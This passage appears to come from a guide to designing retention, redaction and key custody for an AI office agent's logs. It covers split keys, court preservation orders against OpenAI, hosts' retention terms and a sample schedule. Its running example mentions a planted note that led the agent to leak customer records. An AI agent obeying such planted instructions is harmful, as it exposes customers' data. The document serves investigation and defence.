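| Field-level redaction | Chosen details, such as a phone number | Anyone who sees only the redacted version | Free text still identifies the person, or the redaction removes evidence |
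| Selective disclosure | Entries outside the investigation | Auditors and opponents in a dispute | Somebody obtains a key that opens many entries |
| Split key custody | All the content under the key | A single dishonest or careless insider | Holders collude, or lose so many shares that nobody can read the content |

Pseudonyms work best for metadata. If the firm changed Lind's code every month, a thief would have more trouble piecing together her history. But a trigger that counts how many people's records went to one address in a week works only if each person's code stays the same for at least that week.

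The log stays verifiable after redaction only if the firm plans for it. If the software makes one commitment for the whole letter, removing the brother's phone number makes the check fail. If it commits to each field separately, with its own salt, the firm can reveal the refund amount and prove it is genuine while withholding the phone number. This works well for database results, but somebody has to divide a letter into fields first.

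The design by Bindschaedler and colleagues is a good example of selective disclosure. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and can't use them to calculate any others. But the software derives the keys for each batch of events from a batch key, and the researchers acknowledge that a subpoena for the batch key would expose every event in the batch. The scheme therefore protects bystanders only when the firm, rather than a court, chooses what to disclose.

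With *split key custody*, no single person can read the content. To split a key *k* among three people, the software picks a random number *a* and gives them the values of *f*(*x*) = *k* + *ax* at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, calculated modulo a large prime number. Any two values determine the line and therefore the key, *k* = *f*(0). A single value is consistent with every possible key. The holders might be the head of security, the data protection officer and an employee representative, so a manager who holds one value would have to persuade another holder before reading an employee's requests.

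Splitting a key into three shares, any two of which can rebuild it, makes deletion harder. At least two holders have to destroy their shares, and the firm can't easily verify that they did.

### When a court stops deletion

On 13 May 2025, in *The New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI, US Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output, even if users had asked for its deletion or privacy law required it. The publishers feared that people who had used ChatGPT to get around paywalls were deleting the evidence. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

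The order affected consumer accounts and ordinary business customers of OpenAI's API. According to OpenAI, it did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero-retention contracts, whose content the company did not store.

The duty to save new output ended on 26 September 2025, although OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved and continue preserving data from accounts the publishers had flagged. In November Wang ordered it to hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI wanted to search them and disclose only the relevant ones, arguing that more than 99.99% had nothing to do with the case. Stein upheld Wang's order in January 2026.

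OpenAI had kept those 20 million conversations, dated from December 2022 to November 2024, in the ordinary course of business, so the publishers could obtain them without the preservation order. Anything a firm keeps can become evidence in a dispute unrelated to why the firm kept it. A log kept to investigate an agent's mistakes could be used in a divorce, dismissal or patent case.

Encryption does little to help here, because a court that can order the firm to produce a letter can also order it to decrypt the letter. Splitting custody of the key may delay this but not prevent it. The firm is reliably protected only if it deleted the letter on schedule, before it had any duty to preserve it. Destroying keys after that duty begins could be unlawful destruction of evidence.

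The deletion software therefore needs a way to place a hold on particular entries, suspending their deletion while everything else continues to expire. A hold should list the entries it covers, who approved it and when someone will review it, and the log should record the hold itself. The review date is needed because a forgotten hold can keep entries in a thirty-day buffer permanently. When the hold ends, the software should immediately destroy any key whose normal deletion date has passed.

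Under Article 48 of the GDPR, an order for personal data from a court outside the EU is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance, though the firm may have other grounds for transferring the data. A European firm that uses an American model host may not get to decide how to respond, because the order goes to the host.

### What model hosts keep

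A model's host receives everything the model reads, so its retention period can matter as much as the firm's own. Under terms published in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic generally deleted business customers' inputs and outputs within 30 days, while Google's Gemini API kept them for 55 days to detect abuse. OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, kept data for up to 90 days after a user deleted it, compared with 30 days for ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Companies change these terms often, so a firm should rely on its current contract.

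Hosts can keep flagged content much longer. Anthropic's terms allowed it to keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if it had flagged them as breaking its usage policy, and the related safety scores for up to seven. This might not preserve evidence of the office leak, because a host's software may not flag a planted note that politely asks for customer records.

Some customers can negotiate *zero retention*, under which the host does not store their content after returning the reply. Even then, Anthropic kept the results of its safety checks, and OpenAI kept files and conversations saved through its storage features until the customer deleted them.

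On day 40 of the office example, a host that keeps content for 30 days would still have the requests from day 12, but only for another two days. It would have deleted its copy of the planted email from day 1, though the planted note might survive because the runtime sent it to the model again on day 12. A host that keeps content for 55 days would still have both the email and the day 12 requests. With zero retention, the firm's own log would be the only record of what the model received. Even if the host has a copy, the firm may have no right to see it.

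Zero retention protects customers from the host, from thieves who break into its systems and from court orders addressed to it. It also removes much of the evidence that Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have, unless the firm keeps that evidence itself. As a compromise, a host could sign a salted hash of each request and reply, return the signature and salt to the firm as a receipt, and keep nothing. The firm could later prove that its copy matched what the model received and produced. The firm could still withhold an entire exchange, so the host would also have to number the receipts.

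### A retention schedule for the office agent

The schedule below combines these methods. It assumes a firm in the EU whose agent is not a high-risk system. The last column shows whether each period is based on law, the practice of data protection authorities or judgement.

| Data | Trigger | Period | Key holder | Who may read it | Deletion event | Basis of the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
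| Metadata on every step | None | 12 months | Security team | Security staff, auditor | Software deletes the fields and salt, and keeps the entry's hash | Authority practice: CNIL's advice on access logs |
| Ordinary content | None | 30 days | Automatic key service | Nobody, unless two people approve | Key service destroys the key | Judgement |
| Memory note and its source | Agent writes to memory | 90 days | Automatic key service | Named investigators | Key destroyed, and the note expires from memory | Judgement |
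| Full task | Bulk export, unusual payment or another content trigger | 90 days | Any two of three: head of security, data protection officer, employee representative | Named investigators | At least two holders destroy their shares | Judgement |
| Changes to permissions, tools or the log | Every change | 12 months | Security team | Security staff, auditor | Key destroyed | Judgement, by analogy with access logs |
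| Disputed task | Complaint or legal claim | Until the dispute ends | Legal team | Legal team; the customer on request | Case closes | Law allows it while the claim needs it |
| Breach record | Confirmed breach | 3 years | Data protection officer | Data protection officer, authority | End of the period | Law requires the record; judgement sets the length |
| Entries under a hold | Binding order | Until release | Outside lawyer | Whoever the order names | Hold ends | Law |
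| Entry hashes and signed roots | None | 5 years | No key | Anyone checking the log | End of the period | Judgement |

No law sets any of these periods in days. Sharif's draft recommends at least six months for systems that are not high-risk, but no EU law requires that for an office agent. If the agent became high-risk, the metadata would satisfy the AI Act's six-month minimum as long as it included the events the Act requires.

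The 12-month period for metadata is the most likely to need changing between countries. For example, an Italian employer without a union agreement might have to remove whatever identifies employees from mail records after 21 days. The 30-day period for ordinary content is a guess about how long complaints and attacks take to surface, and the firm should replace it once it has its own figures. The firm also needs an extra legal ground for health data in the buffer, which the schedule doesn't supply.

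Notes in the agent's memory expire after 90 days because a note that outlived its log record could cause harm after the evidence of where it came from was deleted. An employee who wants to keep a note longer can renew it, which creates a new record.

The firm should test deletion as well as recording. Twice a year, somebody could restore an old backup and try to read a letter that should have expired. If they can read it, a copy of a key has survived.

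When the firm learns of the leak on day 40, the triggers have preserved the planted note, its source email and the full task from day 12. The keys to these 32 entries would expire on days 91 and 102, so the firm places a hold on them and on any ordinary tasks in the buffer that it needs for comparison. The keys for ordinary letters from the first ten days, including Lind's, no longer exist, but an auditor can still verify that the agent opened her letter on day 5 and that nobody has altered the entry since.
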